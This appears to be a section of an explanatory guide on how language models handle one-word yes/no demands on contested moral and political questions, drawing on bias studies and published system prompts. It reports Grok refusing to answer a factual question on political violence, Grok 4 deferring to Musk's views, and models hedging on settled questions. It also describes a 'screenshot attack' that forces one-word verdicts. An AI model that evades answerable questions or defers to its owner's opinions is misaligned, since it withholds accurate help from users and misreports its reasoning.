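In the European Union, people affected by an automated decision can have a legal right to an explanation. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits companies from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone. There are exceptions, such as for some contracts, but the person can usually ask for human review and is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank may therefore still have these duties if a clerk routinely follows a model's "No". In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that the explanation must be understandable and that a complex formula isn't enough. A bare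 "No" isn't enough either, so a company that uses one needs records of the data and procedure behind it. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. In late 2026, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for demanding an explanation.

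## Should a model accept a one-word demand on a moral or contested question?

A model should usually accept a one-word demand when the evidence settles the question, even if the subject is controversial. When people disagree because of their values, a one-word answer can make a near-even choice look like a firm conviction. In tests, the wording of the question often determined which word a model picked. "I do not know" is often inaccurate too, because the model may know all the relevant facts. Declining the format and briefly explaining why is more accurate, but it overrides users who may have good reasons for wanting one word.

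### Four reasons not to say "Yes" or "No"

A model may lack a fact that some people know, or nobody may know the answer. Informed people may disagree because they hold different values. The question may also rest on a false premise. The questions below all concern assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a patient end their life.

| Question | Situation | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did our local hospital's ethics committee discuss assisted dying last week? | The model lacks the fact | I do not know |
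| Will most countries allow assisted dying in 2100? | Nobody knows | I do not know |
| Is it wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end her life? | People disagree on values | People who agree on the facts disagree about this |
| Has the US Supreme Court reversed its 1997 ruling that patients have a right to assisted suicide? | False premise | The court ruled that there was no such right |

"I do not know" is accurate only for the first two questions. For the third, it suggests that more information would settle the matter, but the disagreement could remain even if the model had access to every relevant law, study and argument. For the fourth, "No" would be true but misleading, as in the earlier question about antibiotics for flu.

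A question about a controversial subject can still have a clear answer. If asked whether assisted dying is legal in the Netherlands, a model that knows it is and replies "I do not know" is being evasive. Similarly, in 2025 one version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would not say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Several studies support the narrower claim that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Grok could have reported that and explained that "more violent" might mean more attacks or more deaths.

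Models often decline to pick a side when they are offered a more specific option than "I do not know". *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked which of two values they preferred. They chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned all those replies into preferences. But these rates don't prove that the models were undecided each time, because listing an option can make models more likely to choose it, as it did in the logic puzzles described earlier.

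### Forcing models to take a political side

Researchers have often measured models' politics with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four permitted answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier papers had used prompts meant to make models pick one of the four. Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models with and without such prompts.

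Without an instruction forcing a choice, even the most compliant model picked a permitted answer only 76% of the time, and four of the ten never did. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the replies that picked none. Of these, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals to answer. Forcing a choice mostly replaced a balanced reply with a one-sided one, although some earlier papers had presented it as a way to uncover a model's true bias.

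Small changes in the prompt's wording changed the results. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model's did so on 14. Both models' overall results moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, although they always stayed on the libertarian left.

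Röttger and colleagues also had these two models write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither changed in the other direction on any statement. Röttger and colleagues describe the new answers as generally more right-leaning and libertarian. But a real move to the right should also make a model accept some right-wing statements it had rejected, and this didn't happen. A general tendency to disagree when writing freely would explain the results better.

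Those models are old, and the later results reviewed in *GYROval* (2026) conflict on how forced choice changes measured values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers were close to random once they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across formats. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave the same models a Swiss election questionnaire and questions from real Swiss referendums, and concluded that their political lean also depends on which set of questions researchers use.

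Forced choice is still practical for large studies. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of replies to the Political Compass Test, which would have taken far more computing in free text, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. This supports using the test to compare averages. But a user who demands one word on one issue gets a single answer, which this evidence doesn't make reliable. GPT-3.5, for example, stayed on the libertarian left overall while contradicting itself on more than a third of the statements.

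### "No" to both versions of a dilemma

Users are more likely to meet the same problem in moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first study gave 285 Americans and the models 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, tested reworded dilemmas and everyday problems from a Reddit forum.

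The models showed both omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over taking action, and a preference for the word "No". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the difference with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "No" to "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" may prefer inaction. If it also answers "No" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", it has contradicted itself.

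According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between such versions, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models also showed a large omission bias. They chose to help others about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

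Chatbot training is a likely cause of these biases. Cheung and colleagues found strong biases in the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the base model or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, and the researchers did not test whether biased advice changes what people do.

Offering "I do not know" might not remove the preference for inaction. If an employee asks whether to report a dangerous practice at work and the model abstains, the employee may well do nothing, which is the outcome these models already favored too often.

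### A word, a position or a verdict

A model can prefer "No" because it favors the word itself, because it favors the word's position in the prompt, or because it tends to reject whatever it is asked about. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes with 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each prompt described one of 20 dilemmas and asked either whether the model approved of a course of action or whether it opposed it. Huang also swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompts.

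Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports a course when "Yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability when "No" does. The bias is

$$b = p_+ - p_-$$

A consistent model scores 0 and one that always answers "No" scores −1. With "yes" first in the prompt and reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to a preference for the word "No" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever option comes last. Putting "no" first reverses the effect of option order, which leaves a bias of about −0.49. Some of this model's replies were unusable, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the bias is clearly large. Turning reasoning on moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

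GPT-5.6-Luna's yes-no score without reasoning was only −0.08. But when Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and balanced their order and meaning, the model leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42. It tended to agree both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. A preference for the word "No" may have hidden this tendency in the yes-no version. So replacing words with letters, which reduced bias in the factual tests described earlier, could expose a new bias in another model.

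The wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. Huang measured this separately by asking models to rate each course on number scales, which gave a preference θ between −1 and 1. Each model's yes-no answers then roughly followed

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\theta \pm m)/s\right)}$$

where m is how far the wording shifts the answer and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course to supporting it. Suppose m = −0.3 and s = 0.3. If the model is evenly divided, with θ = 0, it supports the course 27% of the time when support means "Yes" and 73% when support means "No". If θ = 0.9, the figures are 88% and 98%. In the first case, a one-word verdict reflects the wording more than any preference, but the user sees the same word in both.

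A model can also have a clear preference on a question that divides people. Its one-word answer may then be stable, and "I do not know" would misreport that preference. The one-word answer also has a drawback, because the model would present the same side of the dispute to everyone who asked.

Letting models answer in their own words removed most of these difficulties. Huang asked them to state a decision without fixed options, then had other models from two families classify the replies. Both families found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same reply. The decisions also agreed well with the number ratings (median correlation 0.87). The two-call method described earlier, in which a second call turns a free answer into one word, should therefore suit moral questions too. However, the models may have seen these well-known dilemmas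 in training, and a consistent verdict can still be morally wrong.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic lets Claude refuse a one-word demand. Under the system prompt that Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, when a user wants one word on a contested issue, "Claude can decline the short form, give a nuanced answer" and explain why. The word "can" means Claude may also comply. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, contains the same rule for Claude's website and phone apps. Developers who build separate programs on Claude write different prompts.

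The November prompt also distinguishes some of the situations that "I do not know" treats as the same. For questions about politicians and parties, it instructs Claude to state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and to give no verdict on what people still dispute. On contested political topics in general, Claude "needn't deny having opinions, but can decline to share them". "I would rather not say" fits that instruction, while "I do not know" could falsely imply that the model has no view.

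Simon Willison, a programmer who follows changes to these prompts, connects an earlier version of the one-word rule to a "screenshot attack", in which someone forces a model to answer yes or no to a controversial question. A screenshot of the answer can then circulate without showing the pressure or context that produced it.

xAI gave Grok a similar permission in 2025. A third-party copy of its prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), covers subjective political questions that force "a certain format or partisan response". Grok "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" and look for a non-partisan view. The rule may have changed since, and published prompts are an imperfect guide to what Grok actually receives. Willison noticed in July 2025 that a line blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts.

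That month, xAI also disclosed that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said (company statement in Willison, 2025). A one-word answer would have hidden this problem. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis".

OpenAI's published rules appear to leave more to the user. The 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version. If that rule is still a default, a user could ask ChatGPT to stop being neutral and give a verdict. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go", so ChatGPT may not always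 follow it.

### Refusing without being evasive

A model that is allowed to refuse a one-word answer has to decide which questions are contested, and it can get this wrong. It might treat a settled fact as a matter of opinion because the subject is political, as Grok did when it asked for neutral statistics. It might also hedge on a moral question on which people broadly agree, such as "Was slavery wrong?", where "Yes" is a good answer.

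Users may also have sound reasons for the format. Someone who has read the arguments about assisted dying may only want to know which way the model leans, and a researcher may need thousands of comparable replies. A balanced three-paragraph reply would not give the first person what they asked for, and the researcher's software could not process it. Researchers sometimes insist on an answer for this reason. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose an option anyway. The resulting answers can be compared with people's, but a table of results does not show which ones the models gave only after being told to choose.

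Relabeling the options can also undermine such comparisons. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments. They conclude that earlier claims about those judgments do not hold. A researcher who needs forced answers should therefore vary the labels, order and wording, and report how often the verdict changes.

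In a conversation, the model can decline the format in a single sentence, such as "People who agree on the facts disagree about this, mainly over whether a patient's choice outweighs a doctor's duty to preserve life." That is quick to read and more informative than any of the three permitted answers. If the user still wants the model's own verdict, the model can give one and, if the choice was close, say so.

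The user can also rephrase a contested question so that one word can answer it. "Is assisted dying wrong?" has no agreed answer, but "Does the law in my country allow it?" does, and so does "Would a strict utilitarian allow it if it reduced total suffering?" Requests for personal advice are harder to rephrase this way. Someone deciding whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate wants a recommendation, not a survey of moral theories. The model could reasonably say "Yes" when asked whether to leave, but the user should check that it also says "No" when asked whether to stay.

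A program that reads the model's answers can't handle an unexpected sentence, but its developer could add "nobody knows", "people disagree on values" and "false premise" to the separate labels described earlier. Tests of these labels should include questions about settled facts on controversial subjects, to check whether the model uses "people disagree on values" to avoid questions it could answer.
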